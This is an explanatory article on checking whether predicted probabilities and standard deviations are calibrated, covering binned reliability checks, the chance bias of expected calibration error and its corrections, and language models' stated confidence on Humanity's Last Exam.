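# Checking whether predicted uncertainty is calibrated when the true probabilities are unknown

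## What can be checked when each input has only one outcome

Many predictive models attach a measure of uncertainty to each prediction. A weather model gives a probability of rain, and an image classifier gives a probability for each label. A model that estimates blood pressure from a wrist sensor may also give a standard deviation, which measures how far the actual pressure typically lies from the estimate. A model is calibrated if, among all its predictions with the same stated uncertainty, outcomes occur as often, or vary as much, as stated.

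People act on these numbers, so errors in them can lead to bad decisions. *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models* (Harris, Bench and colleagues, 2026) describes a clinician who starts treatment when a 95% interval for some measurement lies entirely above a limit. If such intervals contain the true value only 80% of the time, the clinician is overconfident. Predicted probabilities raise the same problem. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) shows that when a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss, acting only above a predicted probability of 0.8 gives the lowest expected loss. That threshold is right only if events predicted at 0.8 occur about 80% of the time.

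Checking this is awkward because nobody observes a probability. Each input usually comes with a single outcome: it rained or it did not.

### One forecast, one outcome

Silva Filho and colleagues reproduce an explanation of an 80% chance of rain that the Met Office, Britain's weather service, used to have on its website. A dry day does not make the forecast wrong, because an 80% chance of rain leaves a 20% chance of no rain. But over many days with an 80% forecast, we should expect rain on about 80% of them.

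The outcome of one day is weak evidence about whether a forecast was right. Suppose the forecast is an 80% chance of rain, and it rains. Rain had probability 0.8 if the forecast was right and 0.6 if the real chance was 60%, so the wet day favours 80% over 60% by a factor of only 1.33. A single day can disprove a forecast only if the forecast was exactly 0% or 100%.

A single outcome is also usually weak evidence about whether a predicted standard deviation is correct. Suppose a model predicts 20 °C with a standard deviation of 2 °C, and the thermometer reads 23 °C. The residual, the observed outcome minus the predicted value, is 3 °C. If temperatures follow a bell curve centered on the prediction, a reading of 23 °C is about equally likely under a standard deviation of 2 °C and one of 5 °C. A residual of 15 °C would be real evidence against the smaller value, but ordinary residuals are consistent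 with a wide range of standard deviations.

Ideally, one would compare the forecast with the true probabilities of the possible outcomes for a given input, but a single outcome reveals almost nothing about them. Zhao, Ma and Ermon (2020), in *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting*, note that each input usually appears at most once in a dataset (two identical photographs are unlikely), and that inferring a whole distribution from one sample is close to impossible without strong assumptions. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, add that one cannot tell from outcomes alone whether the true probabilities are all 0 or 1 or lie somewhere in between. For example, if 50 of 100 patients survive five years, each may have had a 50% chance, or 50 may have been certain to live and 50 certain to die. The records would look the same in both cases if no available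 measurement separated the two groups.

The idea of a "true" probability is also open to a philosophical objection. Höltgen (2026) argues in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* that every probability depends on how somebody has chosen to describe the situation. Doctors told Angelina Jolie that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, presumably based on its frequency among women with a particular gene mutation. A different description of her would have given a different number. Calibration can be checked without settling this dispute, because the check compares forecasts with counts of outcomes. In Höltgen's example, roughly 60 of 100 events predicted at 0.6 should occur, compared with roughly 90 of 100 predicted at 0.9.

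### The two calibration conditions

Let X be an input drawn at random, Y its outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not) and f(X) the predicted probability. The condition for a calibrated probability is

E[Y | f(X)] = f(X).

The left side is the average outcome among all inputs that receive the same prediction. For outcomes of 0 and 1, this is the frequency of the event. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) gives the example of a diagnostic system, where about 70% of all patients with a predicted probability of 70% should have the disease.

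The average is over all inputs with the same f(X), which may otherwise be very different. The condition can therefore be checked, since many patients can share a prediction even if no two have identical medical records. But it is also weak. In a group with a prediction of 0.7, every patient may have a true probability of 0.7, or half may have 0.5 and half 0.9, and the frequency is 70% either way. *Evaluating probability forecasts* (2012) uses the term "quasi-bucket" for a group whose true probabilities differ.

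With more than two classes, calibration can be checked in stronger or weaker versions. The strongest requires that, among inputs given the same full list of class probabilities, the classes occur in those proportions. A much weaker version, confidence calibration, requires only that, among inputs whose top-ranked class is given the same probability, that class is correct with that frequency. Silva Filho and colleagues rightly complain that authors do not always notice how much weaker it is.

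For numerical predictions, a model gives a predicted value μ(X) and a stated variance σ²(X), the square of the standard deviation. Levi, Gispan and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks*, carried the idea over by putting the squared residual where the classification condition has the rate of mistakes:

E[(Y − μ(X))² | σ²(X) = σ²] = σ², for every value of σ.

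Among all predictions with a stated standard deviation of 2 °C, the squared residuals should average 4.

### The binned check

Neither condition can be checked directly on a dataset, because a model that outputs continuous numbers rarely outputs the same number twice. The usual remedy is to treat nearly equal predictions as equal.

1. Run the model on held-out data, meaning examples that played no part in training or adjusting it, and record each prediction, its stated uncertainty and the outcome.
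2. Sort the predictions by stated probability or stated standard deviation.
3. Cut the sorted list into groups, called bins. Equal-width bins cover equal ranges of the stated value (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on). Equal-size bins hold equal numbers of predictions.
4. Compare stated and observed values in each bin. For probabilities, compare the average prediction with the frequency of the event. For numerical predictions, compare the root mean variance (RMV), which is the square root of the average stated variance, with the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared residual.
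5. Plot one point per bin, with the stated value on the horizontal axis and the observed value on the vertical axis. This plot is a reliability diagram, and a calibrated model's points lie close to the diagonal.

In a plot of accuracy against the stated probability of being correct, a point below the diagonal means overconfidence. But in a plot of RMSE against RMV, an overconfident point lies above the diagonal, because the errors are larger than stated.

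A single score can summarize the diagram further. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps for probabilities, and the expected normalized calibration error (ENCE) does the same for numerical predictions.

The example below uses a table of 123 rain forecasts, grouped into equal-width bins, that Hallenbeck published in 1920. The third column gives the expected number of rains if every forecast were at the middle of its bin, a simplification that Silva Filho and colleagues also make.

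| Stated probability | Forecasts | Rains expected | Rains observed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10–19% | 22 | 3.3 | 4 |
| 20–29% | 31 | 7.8 | 7 |
| 30–39% | 18 | 6.3 | 6 |
| 40–49% | 15 | 6.8 | 8 |
| 50–59% | 13 | 7.2 | 8 |
| 60–69% | 15 | 9.8 | 11 |
| 70–79% | 7 | 5.3 | 6 |
| 80–89% | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 90% and above | 1 | 1.0 | 1 |

Every bin from 40% upwards had more rain than forecast, with 35 rainy days in total against about 31 expected. The forecaster may have been slightly too cautious, but the table is also quite compatible with perfect calibration, because if the days were independent, a perfectly calibrated forecaster's count would typically differ from 31 by three or four. Weather on successive days is not independent, and *Evaluating probability forecasts* reports a concern in meteorology that error margins computed as if it were are too narrow. Finite samples always produce such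 gaps, so even a perfectly calibrated model gets a score above zero on average, and this average is its chance value.

The choice of bins can affect the result. Equal-width bins can leave most of the data in one or two bins because, as Harris and colleagues point out, classifiers often give most of their predictions a probability near 1. Only a few bins then contribute to the score. Equal-size bins avoid this but may put quite different predictions in the same bin where data are sparse. For the number of bins, Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, suggests the square root of the number of data points as a rule of thumb and adds that no best value exists. With small samples, the number chosen can determine whether the forecasts appear calibrated. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020), the reliability diagram for one set of daily rain forecasts for Niamey,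 Niger, covering a single July to September, changes drastically between 9, 10 and 11 bins.

Binning assumes that predictions in the same bin can be treated as one. If predictions of 0.81 and 0.89 share a bin, the check counts both as about 0.85 and cannot detect differences in calibration between them. As Chatterjee and Barber note, the binned score is the calibration error of a coarser model that replaces each prediction with the average of its bin. In Hallenbeck's table, merging the four bins below 50% gives an average forecast of 28% and an observed frequency of 29%, because the small shortfalls between 20% and 39% offset the small excesses on either side.

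The check is trustworthy if the gap between stated and observed frequency changes slowly from one prediction to the next. Without some assumption of this kind, no method is reliable. Chatterjee and Barber adapt a result for models whose predictions fill some interval around 0.5. For every estimator and every sample size, there are data distributions for which the estimate of the mean squared gap is off by about one eighth on average, which is the squared gap of a model whose stated frequencies are wrong by 35 percentage points. In these distributions, the true frequencies jump between neighbouring predictions, which Chatterjee and Barber think seldom happens with standard classifiers. The test data cannot fully confirm that the gap changes slowly, so this remains an assumption about the model.

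Weather forecasters were early users of the practice. The US Weather Bureau office at Roswell, New Mexico, was issuing numerical rain probabilities by 1920, and the National Weather Service began a nationwide public programme in 1965. This history left meteorology with what *Probability forecasting in meteorology* calls "very large sets of probability forecasts", which researchers had evaluated in detail. Medical statisticians check risk models in much the same way. In a Hosmer–Lemeshow plot, described in *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*, they sort patients into tenths by predicted risk and compare each group's event rate with its average prediction.

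### Noise and prediction error

For numerical predictions there is a further question of what a squared residual measures. Fix one input x and write m(x) = E[Y | x] for the mean of its true outcome distribution. The residual splits into two parts:

Y − μ(x) = (Y − m(x)) + (m(x) − μ(x)).

The first bracket is the outcome's random departure from its own mean. The second is the model's error about that mean, and for a fixed x it is a constant. Squaring and averaging over the possible outcomes gives

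E[(Y − μ(x))² | x] = E[(Y − m(x))² | x] + 2(m(x) − μ(x)) · E[Y − m(x) | x] + (m(x) − μ(x))².

The middle term vanishes because Y − m(x) averages to zero. The first term is by definition the variance of the outcome, so

E[(Y − μ(x))² | x] = Var(Y | x) + (E[Y | x] − μ(x))².

Mean squared residuals combine noise in the outcome with error in the prediction. If the temperature on a certain kind of day has a standard deviation of 2 °C and the model's prediction is 1 °C off the true mean, the mean squared residual is 4 + 1 = 5. It is also 5 if the standard deviation is 1 °C and the prediction is 2 °C off. A check that compares the stated variance with the mean squared residual passes a variance of 5 in both cases. In the first case it fails a variance of 4, even though that is the true variance of the noise.

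Whether it is fair to fail a model this way depends on what the stated variance is supposed to cover. The condition from Levi and colleagues treats it as a forecast of the total squared error. But many models learn a variance that can only be accurate as an estimate of the noise (aleatoric uncertainty), and not of the error that comes from what the model hasn't learned (epistemic uncertainty). Pernot (2023) notes in *Calibration in Machine Learning Uncertainty Quantification* that the systematic errors of machine learning models are seldom negligible, so the stated uncertainty often has to cover both parts, and the validation then has to count both. With only one outcome per input, we can't separate the two.

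The same algebra applies to probabilities. If the true probability is p and the forecast is f, the expected squared difference between outcome and forecast is p(1 − p) + (p − f)². With p = 0.8 and f = 0.7, that is 0.16 + 0.01, so almost all of it is noise in the outcome rather than error in the forecast. Averaging the squared differences doesn't remove this noise, because squares are never negative and so can't cancel. Comparing forecasts with observed frequencies avoids the problem, because averaging the outcomes before taking the difference cancels most of the noise.

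It also matters whether an analyst computes the mean square of the residuals in a bin or their variance. The variance subtracts the bin's average residual first:

mean square = variance + (average residual)².

If the noise in a bin has a standard deviation of 1 and the model overshoots every time by 2, the mean square of the residuals is 5 and their variance is 1, so an analyst who uses the variance would miss the overshoot completely. If the model instead overshoots by 2 on half the inputs and undershoots by 2 on the other half, the average residual is zero, and the mean square and variance are both 5. The variance therefore removes only the error that all inputs in the bin share, and it can still include model error as well as noise.

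### Four levels of calibration

The checks so far use groups with similar stated uncertainty, but we can also check agreement over larger or smaller sets. Pernot distinguishes these cases as follows.

- Average calibration is agreement over the whole test set, without grouping.
- Consistency is agreement within groups of predictions that state similar uncertainty, which is what a reliability diagram shows.
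- Adaptivity is agreement within groups of inputs that share some feature, such as molecules of similar mass.
- Individual calibration is agreement for every single input.

Medical statisticians rank the calibration of risk models in a similar way, from "mean" through "weak" and "moderate" to "strong". Moderate calibration means that E[Y | f(X)] = f(X). Strong calibration requires the correct risk for every combination of patient characteristics, and it "occurs only in utopia" according to the title of an abstract by Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues (2016).

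Average calibration is easy to test and easy to pass for bad reasons. Consider 200 predictions in two groups:

| | Stated standard deviation | Observed RMSE | Stated variance | Mean squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 predictions | 1 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| 100 predictions | 3 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| All 200 | | | 5 | 5 |

Both averages are 5, but the errors are three times as large as stated in one group and a third as large as stated in the other. The model is most confident where its errors are largest. Grouping the predictions by stated standard deviation reveals this.

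Another useful check is to divide each residual by its own stated standard deviation, which gives a z-score. The mean squared z-score (ZMS) should be 1. Here it is 9 in one group and 1/9 in the other, about 4.6 overall, so the ZMS reveals a problem that the comparison of averages misses. But it can fail in the same way, since two equal-sized groups with values of 1.9 and 0.1 also average to 1. *On Individual Risk* (2014) treats overall calibration of probability forecasts as a minimal "sanity check", and that seems right for variances too, because failing the check discredits a model but a model that passes may still be miscalibrated within each group.

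A model can pass a consistency check and still state the wrong uncertainty for some groups of inputs. For example, a blood pressure model might state a standard deviation of 2 for everyone, while its mean squared error is 1 for patients with a clean sensor signal and 7 for an equal number with a noisy one. The average error of 4 matches the stated variance, so the reliability diagram shows a single point on the diagonal, but the error bars are too short for patients with noisy signals. Splitting by signal quality, as Harris and colleagues recommend, finds the problem. A calibrated uncertainty can also be useless for telling good predictions from bad ones, as it is here, because every patient gets the same value. Levi and colleagues therefore report both the calibration error and how much the stated standard deviations vary.

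Which features to group by depends partly on what the predictions are for. Höltgen proves that a forecaster whose predictions are calibrated on every set of cases with equal stakes can calculate a policy's total gain in advance, without knowing which individual events will occur. A bank whose loans vary widely in size would therefore want its default probabilities calibrated separately for small and large loans. Each further split leaves fewer data per group. Pernot recommends at least 100 points per group for reliable error margins on the ZMS, and about 1,000 when large errors are more common than in a bell curve.

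The check stops working when the groups are split until each contains only one input. Zhao and colleagues prove that no test on a finite dataset can verify individual calibration for a deterministic forecaster, one that always gives the same prediction for the same input, when inputs never repeat. Suppose the data come from a noisy process and a forecaster passes a test. Now imagine a second process in which one draw from the noisy process has fixed each input's outcome in advance. Since no input occurs twice, datasets from the two processes look alike, and the forecaster passes just as often. But in the second process each input has only one possible outcome, so any forecast that spreads its probability over a range is wrong. A second, independent outcome for the same input would distinguish the two processes, because in the noisy one it would often differ from the first.

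## A simulated image classifier that is calibrated but appears not to be

Even a perfectly calibrated model will, on average, get a binned score above zero by chance, and with a small test set that score can be large enough to look like a serious fault. Measuring this effect requires a model known to be calibrated, which real data can't supply. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, therefore simulated one with confidences like those of a real image classifier, and it appeared clearly miscalibrated on the usual score.

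### Top-label confidence and the binned score

An image classifier gives a probability for every label, for example 0.8 for cat, 0.15 for dog and 0.05 for everything else. The highest probability, here 0.8, is the top-label confidence. The usual check tests only whether this confidence is calibrated, which is called confidence calibration, and ignores the other probabilities. As Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) explain in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, this turns a problem with many classes into a yes-or-no problem, in which the outcome is 1 if the top label is correct and 0 otherwise.

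For n predictions in K bins, the binned ECE is

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · |accₖ − confₖ|,

where nₖ is the number of predictions in bin k, confₖ is their average confidence and accₖ is the share that are correct. Suppose 150 predictions have an average confidence of 0.95 and 90% are correct, while another 50 have an average confidence of 0.70 and 76% are correct. The ECE is 0.75 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.06 = 0.0525. The model is overconfident in one bin and underconfident in the other, but both gaps count as positive.

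Gruber and Buettner (2022), in *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond*, describe the ECE as still the most common calibration error. When Roelofs and colleagues wrote, its most popular setting was 15 equal-width bins. Their experiments use a variant that squares the gaps, averages them and takes the square root. This gives more weight to very large gaps, which tend to do more harm in practice.

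### The simulation

The real classifier Roelofs and colleagues used was a ResNet-110, a 110-layer neural network, trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

1. They fitted a smooth distribution to the network's top-label confidences. It is very lopsided, with an average confidence of about 98%.
2. They drew 200 confidences from this distribution.
3. For each one they drew an outcome that was "correct" with exactly the stated probability. A prediction at 0.9 was correct with probability 0.9, so the true calibration error was zero.
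4. They computed the binned score with 15 equal-width bins.
5. They repeated the drawing and scoring a million times.

The scores clustered well above zero, and the fitted distribution implies a typical (root mean square) score of about 0.07, or 7 percentage points. The real ResNet-110 scored 0.067, and it is badly overconfident. According to the curve that Roelofs and colleagues fitted to it, its predictions made with 99% confidence are correct only about 80% of the time. A perfectly calibrated model tested on 200 images can therefore score about the same as a badly calibrated one.

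### Why chance alone produces a gap

Suppose a bin contains 20 predictions, all at 0.8 and all calibrated. On average 16 are correct, but exactly 16 are correct only about 22% of the time. The standard error of the observed frequency is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 20) = 0.089, and the average absolute gap between that frequency and 0.8 is about 0.07. Over many repetitions the signed gap averages to zero because the frequencies above and below 0.8 balance out, but the absolute gap does not. Adding more bins doesn't cancel the absolute gaps, since each bin contributes a positive amount on average.

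The squared version of the score makes the size of the effect easy to calculate. In a calibrated bin with nₖ predictions near p, the expected squared gap is p(1 − p)/nₖ. The score multiplies this by the bin's weight, nₖ/n, so nₖ cancels and the bin contributes

p(1 − p)/n.

A bin with one prediction therefore adds as much, on average, as a bin with a hundred at the same confidence. This explains the result for the simulated ResNet-110. About 187 of its 200 predictions fall in the top bin, above 0.933, where p(1 − p) is close to zero. The other 13 or so are spread over the lower bins, and each bin that contains at least one of them adds as much as 0.25/200 on average, so almost all of the score comes from those 13 predictions.

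If the predictions are instead spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average of p(1 − p) is 1/6, and K equal-width bins add up to

K/(6n).

Chatterjee and Barber derive this result, with an extra factor for empty bins that is close to 1 when there are many more predictions than bins. They also prove that, for any model and any bins fixed in advance, sampling shifts the average squared score by at most K/n. The table gives the typical score of a perfectly calibrated model with evenly spread predictions, which is the square root of K/(6n), corrected for empty bins.

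| Predictions | 10 bins | 15 bins | 50 bins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 0.013 | 0.016 | 0.029 |

Halving the chance value takes four times as many predictions or a quarter as many bins. The same bias affects binned scores for numerical predictions, as a later section on molecular energies shows.

The chance value depends on how a model's predictions are spread, so no single table covers every model. As in the simulation, one can compute it for a given model by keeping the predictions fixed, drawing new outcomes with the stated probabilities, computing the score, and repeating the last two steps a thousand times. The average of these scores is the chance value. If the real score exceeds 95% of them, a calibrated model would rarely score that high by chance.

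Some researchers now report a chance value next to the score. In *Mixed neural posterior estimation for simulators with discrete and continuous parameters* (2026), a neural network infers from a simulated neuron's voltage which ion channels the neuron contains. On 500 test cases, the network's ECE was 0.074 after 100 training simulations. After 100,000 simulations it was 0.023, which is close to the chance value. Without that comparison, a reader might think the remaining 0.023 was a calibration error that more training could remove.

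### Small test sets and good models

Gruber and Buettner used an approximate formula and simulated models whose true calibration they knew, and found that the ECE's upward bias grows as the test set shrinks, fastest for the best-calibrated models. This is because noise in a badly calibrated bin makes a large gap a little larger about as often as a little smaller, so most of the noise averages out. In a calibrated bin, the true gap is zero, so noise in either direction makes the measured gap larger.

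Small samples can matter less when a language model is poorly calibrated. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) computed the ECE on random subsets of the 771 examples in WinoBias, a test for gender bias. The average fell from 0.263 with 50 examples to 0.240 with 500, so the smaller samples added only about 0.02 to a large error. The standard deviation between subsets also fell, from 0.038 to 0.008. But subsets of 500 from a pool of 771 share most of their examples, so 0.008 understates how much the ECE would vary between fresh samples.

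The uneven bias makes it hard to tell whether recalibration, which adjusts a trained model's probabilities without retraining it, has worked. Temperature scaling, a common method, divides the network's raw outputs by a single constant before converting them into probabilities. If recalibration succeeds, the model has a smaller true calibration error and therefore a larger upward bias than before, so the measured improvement is too small. Gruber and Buettner found that, with small test sets, the common scores were sometimes worse after recalibration than before.

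They instead recommend comparing Brier scores (the average squared difference between outcome and forecast). Noise in the outcomes can make up most of this score, as the previous section showed, so it is a poor measure of calibration by itself. But an adjustment that maps different forecasts to different values leaves the noise unchanged, because the same inputs still share a forecast afterwards. Subtracting the score before the adjustment from the score after it therefore cancels the noise and gives an unbiased estimate of the change in squared calibration error.

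Chance also limits how small an error a test can detect. In another simulation with known true probabilities, Roelofs and colleagues set the test's threshold so that a perfectly calibrated model would fail 5% of the time. Detecting a true error of 2 percentage points took more than 10,000 predictions. With fewer than 500, the test reliably detected only true errors above 10 points.

### Reducing the bias

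Equal-width bins work badly for a model whose confidences are mostly near 1, because the few predictions outside the top bin produce nearly all the noise. For the simulated ResNet-110 with 200 predictions, switching from 15 equal-width bins to 15 equal-size bins lowers the model's typical chance score from about 0.07 to about 0.03. Roelofs and colleagues compared the two kinds of bins in simulations fitted to ten networks and three image datasets, and equal-size bins gave a smaller bias for all three kinds of binned score they tested. The advantage was smallest on ImageNet, a large photo collection on which the networks' confidences are less concentrated near 1.

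Too many bins let noise in, and too few hide errors that cancel between neighbouring predictions (see the section on cancelling errors). *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (Futami and Fujisawa, 2024) derives upper limits on both effects, assuming that the true frequency changes smoothly with the prediction. With K bins of either kind and n predictions, the limit for noise grows with √(K/n) and the limit for hidden errors shrinks with 1/K. The best balance is a K proportional to the cube root of n. Setting K equal to the cube root gives about 6 bins for 200 predictions and 22 for 10,000, whereas the square-root rule that Valdenegro-Toro suggests gives 14 and 100. The best multiple of the cube root depends on how steeply the true frequency changes, which is unknown in advance. With K chosen this way, the total error falls only with the cube root of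 n, so halving it takes about eight times as much data.

**The debiased estimator.** Meteorologists proposed subtracting the expected noise from each bin, and Kumar and colleagues analysed how much data this saves. The debiased score replaces the squared gap in bin k with

(accₖ − confₖ)² − accₖ(1 − accₖ)/(nₖ − 1).

The second term estimates the squared gap that chance alone would produce. Suppose 14 of 20 predictions at 0.8 are correct. The squared gap is 0.1² = 0.01 and the estimated noise is 0.7 × 0.3/19 = 0.011, so the bin contributes slightly less than zero, and the 10-point gap is not evidence of miscalibration. If 140 of 200 are correct, the squared gap is the same but the noise is only 0.001, so subtracting it leaves about 0.009.

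Kumar and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed is roughly proportional to the number of bins for the uncorrected score, and to the square root of the number of bins for the debiased score. On CIFAR-10, the debiased estimates were much closer to the reference value, especially with few samples or many bins. The correction divides by nₖ − 1, so each bin needs at least two predictions, which is another reason to use equal-size bins. The debiased score can be negative, and reporting zero instead brings back a little of the upward bias.

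**Choosing the number of bins by monotonicity.** Roelofs and colleagues propose a method that chooses the number of bins, K, automatically. They argue that a reasonable model should be correct at least as often when it is more confident, so a dip in accuracy from one bin to the next is probably noise. Their procedure, the monotonic sweep, divides the predictions into equal-size bins, trying one bin, then two, then three and so on. It stops as soon as accuracy falls from any bin to the next and uses the previous number of bins.

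On simulations that imitate real networks, the sweep had about a third less bias on average than the debiased estimator with equal-size bins. For perfectly calibrated models, the debiased estimator did better. The best number of bins for these models is four or fewer, and the sweep tends to choose more.

The choice of score affects which recalibration method people adopt. For each of ten networks, Roelofs and colleagues used each score to pick the best of three methods: temperature scaling, histogram binning (which replaces every confidence in a bin with the bin's observed accuracy) and isotonic regression (which fits a rising step function). They compared these picks with the method that had the lowest true calibration error, as estimated from smooth curves fitted to the data. The picks matched for 3 of the 10 networks using the usual score with 15 equal-width bins, and for 7 using the sweep.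 Random picks would match for about 3.3 networks on average, so the usual score did no better than guessing. But ten networks is a small sample, and the comparison somewhat favours the sweep, because all the smooth curves rise with confidence, as the sweep assumes. Neither score led to the reference method for either of the two ImageNet networks.

The binned ECE averages the absolute gaps between stated probability and observed frequency, and an absolute gap is the gap multiplied by its own sign. It takes that sign from the same outcomes it scores, so noise always counts as error. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by taking the sign from other data. It splits the test data into five parts and, on four of them, fits a curve that predicts the observed frequency from the stated probability. Each prediction in the fifth part gets a +1 if the curve shows it to be too low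 and a −1 if too high. The estimate is the average of this sign times the residual (the outcome minus the stated probability), with each part held out in turn. If the model is calibrated, the signs are unrelated to the held-out outcomes, so the average is zero apart from sampling noise. If the curve gets some signs wrong, the estimate drops, so on average it can only be too low.

To test this, Berta and colleagues took the predictions of 176 real yes-or-no classifiers and replaced the true labels with labels drawn from known probabilities. The median true calibration error was 0.012. Most methods that fit and score on the same outcomes overestimated the error in 69 to 98% of the trials, compared with 13 to 34% for the versions that used held-out data. However, the new estimate is usually too low, with a median of 84% of the true value. An ordinary ECE with 15 equal-size bins was about as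 accurate overall, so using equal-size bins fixes much of the problem for yes-or-no predictions. Methods that reuse the outcomes were better at ranking the models of one dataset by calibration.

### Why the spread of the residuals is not enough

For numerical predictions, the check compares the stated variance with the mean squared residual. The same check fails for class probabilities, even with unlimited data, although a probability p also implies a variance, p(1 − p).

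The clearest case is p = 0.5. The residual is +0.5 if the event happens and −0.5 if it doesn't, so its square is always 0.25, the same as the stated variance. The two match whether the event happens half the time, always or never.

For any other stated probability p, with true frequency q, the mean squared residual is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)(1 − 2p).

Only the second term on the right depends on miscalibration. It shrinks towards zero as p approaches 0.5, which makes the check very insensitive there. At p = 0.45, an error of 10 percentage points changes the mean squared residual by only 0.01. The factor (1 − 2p) also changes sign at 0.5, so an error in q that raises the mean squared residual when p is below 0.5 lowers it when p is above 0.5.

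These opposite effects can cancel. Probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 both have a variance of 0.16, so a check that groups predictions by stated variance puts them in the same bin. Suppose the model states each equally often, and the true frequencies are 0.3 and 0.9.

| Stated probability | Stated variance | True frequency | Mean squared residual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.3 | 0.22 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.9 | 0.10 |
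| Both together | 0.16 | 0.6 | 0.16 |

The model understates the event's probability by 10 percentage points every time, yet the variance across the bin exactly matches the stated variance. Dividing the squared errors by the stated variance doesn't reveal this bias, because the stated variance is the same for both groups. The mean squared z-score (ZMS) is therefore exactly 1.

Checking top-label confidence also misses this error. When the model gives the event a probability of 0.2, its top label is "no event" with a confidence of 0.8, and this label is correct 70% of the time. When the model gives the event a probability of 0.8, its top label is "event", also with a confidence of 0.8, and this label is correct 90% of the time. Together, predictions with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time, so the ECE is zero apart from chance. If the event is a disease, 30% of patients who are told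 "20%" have it.

To find the error, one has to sort the predictions by the probability they give the event itself and compare that probability with how often the event happened. The event happened 30% of the time when the prediction was 0.2, and 90% of the time when it was 0.8. With more than two classes, Kumar and colleagues recommend doing this for each class and averaging the results. In their example, a patient has a 50% chance of a benign tumour, a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer and a 40% chance of something else from a long list. The 10% may matter most, but top-label confidence covers only the 50%. Gruber and Buettner warn that calling a model calibrated on its top label alone "can give a false sense of security".

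Checking every class makes chance a problem again, because ten classes with 15 bins each make 150 bins. In Gruber and Buettner's experiments, a class-by-class score with 100 bins per class consistently gave the highest estimates among the binned and similar scores, and it also depended on the size of the test set.

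## Language models' stated confidence on Humanity's Last Exam

The simplest way to get a probability from a language model is to ask for one, and the reply is often a round number such as 90% or 95%. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) tests these stated confidences on 2,500 expert-level questions, which the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI first released in January 2025. About a quarter are multiple choice, and the rest have short answers that a grader can mark right or wrong.

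### From a stated confidence to a score

In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) prompt each model for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. A second language model then compares the answer with the reference answer and extracts the confidence. If the response contains no confidence, the second model records 100%, so a wrong answer without one counts as maximally overconfident.

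The score is the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, the squared variant of the ECE. In the notation of the previous section, it is

RMS error = √( Σₖ (nₖ / n) · (accₖ − confₖ)² ).

The binning rule comes from earlier work on image classifiers. The official leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, uses the code from *PixMix* (2021) with its default settings. *AugMix* (2019) describes the rule, which puts 100 predictions in each bin. The 2,500 questions therefore make 25 bins.

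### Results in 2025 and 2026

The table first gives Phan and colleagues' figures for the final set of 2,500 questions, then Scale's figures of 1 May 2026, which Wikipedia's article *Humanity's Last Exam* lists by model.

| Results from | Model | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2025 | GPT-4o | 2.7 | 89 |
| | Grok 2 | 3.0 | 87 |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.1 | 84 |
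| | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.6 | 88 |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 6.6 | 82 |
| | o1 | 8.0 | 83 |
| | DeepSeek-R1 (text questions only) | 8.5 | 73 |
| | o3-mini (text questions only) | 13.4 | 80 |
| May 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4 | 51 |
| | GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3 | 38 |
| | Muse Spark | 40.6 | 50 |
| | Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2 | 47 |
| | Kimi K2.5 | 24.4 | 67 |

The leaderboard has since added stronger models. The top model has an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 39, and the second has an accuracy of 46.5% and a calibration error of 20, the lowest on the leaderboard. Calibration figures are missing for some newer models. For example, Scale Labs lists an accuracy of 46.1% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 but doesn't list its calibration error. The leading models of late 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, have published accuracies of 71 to 80% on HLE-Diamond, a refined set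 of 1,000 questions, but apparently no published calibration errors on it.

For the early models, the choice of bins makes almost no difference to the error. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, always with 90% confidence, and gets 50 of them right. If all the answers share one bin, the error is 90 − 5 = 85 points. With ten bins of 100, the error is between 85 and 87 however the right answers are distributed. A separate bin for every answer gives 88.

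By the same reasoning, the RMS error can't be smaller than the difference between a model's average confidence and its accuracy, because the average of the squared gaps is never smaller than the square of the average gap. Yet *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports an average confidence of 93% and an accuracy of 8% for o1, a difference of 85 points, but a calibration error of 83. The calibration errors it reports for o4-mini and o3-mini are also two or three points too low. The cause appears to be the scoring code, whose loop over the bins stops one short, so it omits the most confident answers but still divides by the total number. This lowers a score of 85 to about 83 with 2,500 answers, which hardly matters, but would lower it to about 81 with the 1,000 answers in the example above.

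A large calibration error on HLE does not show that a model is equally overconfident elsewhere. The organizers accepted a short-answer question for review only if several leading models got it wrong, which selects those models' confident mistakes. For example, suppose a model is right on 90% of the questions it answers with 90% confidence. If we keep only the questions it got wrong, its accuracy falls to 0% while its confidence stays at 90%. This affects the early models most, because the filter used models of that generation.

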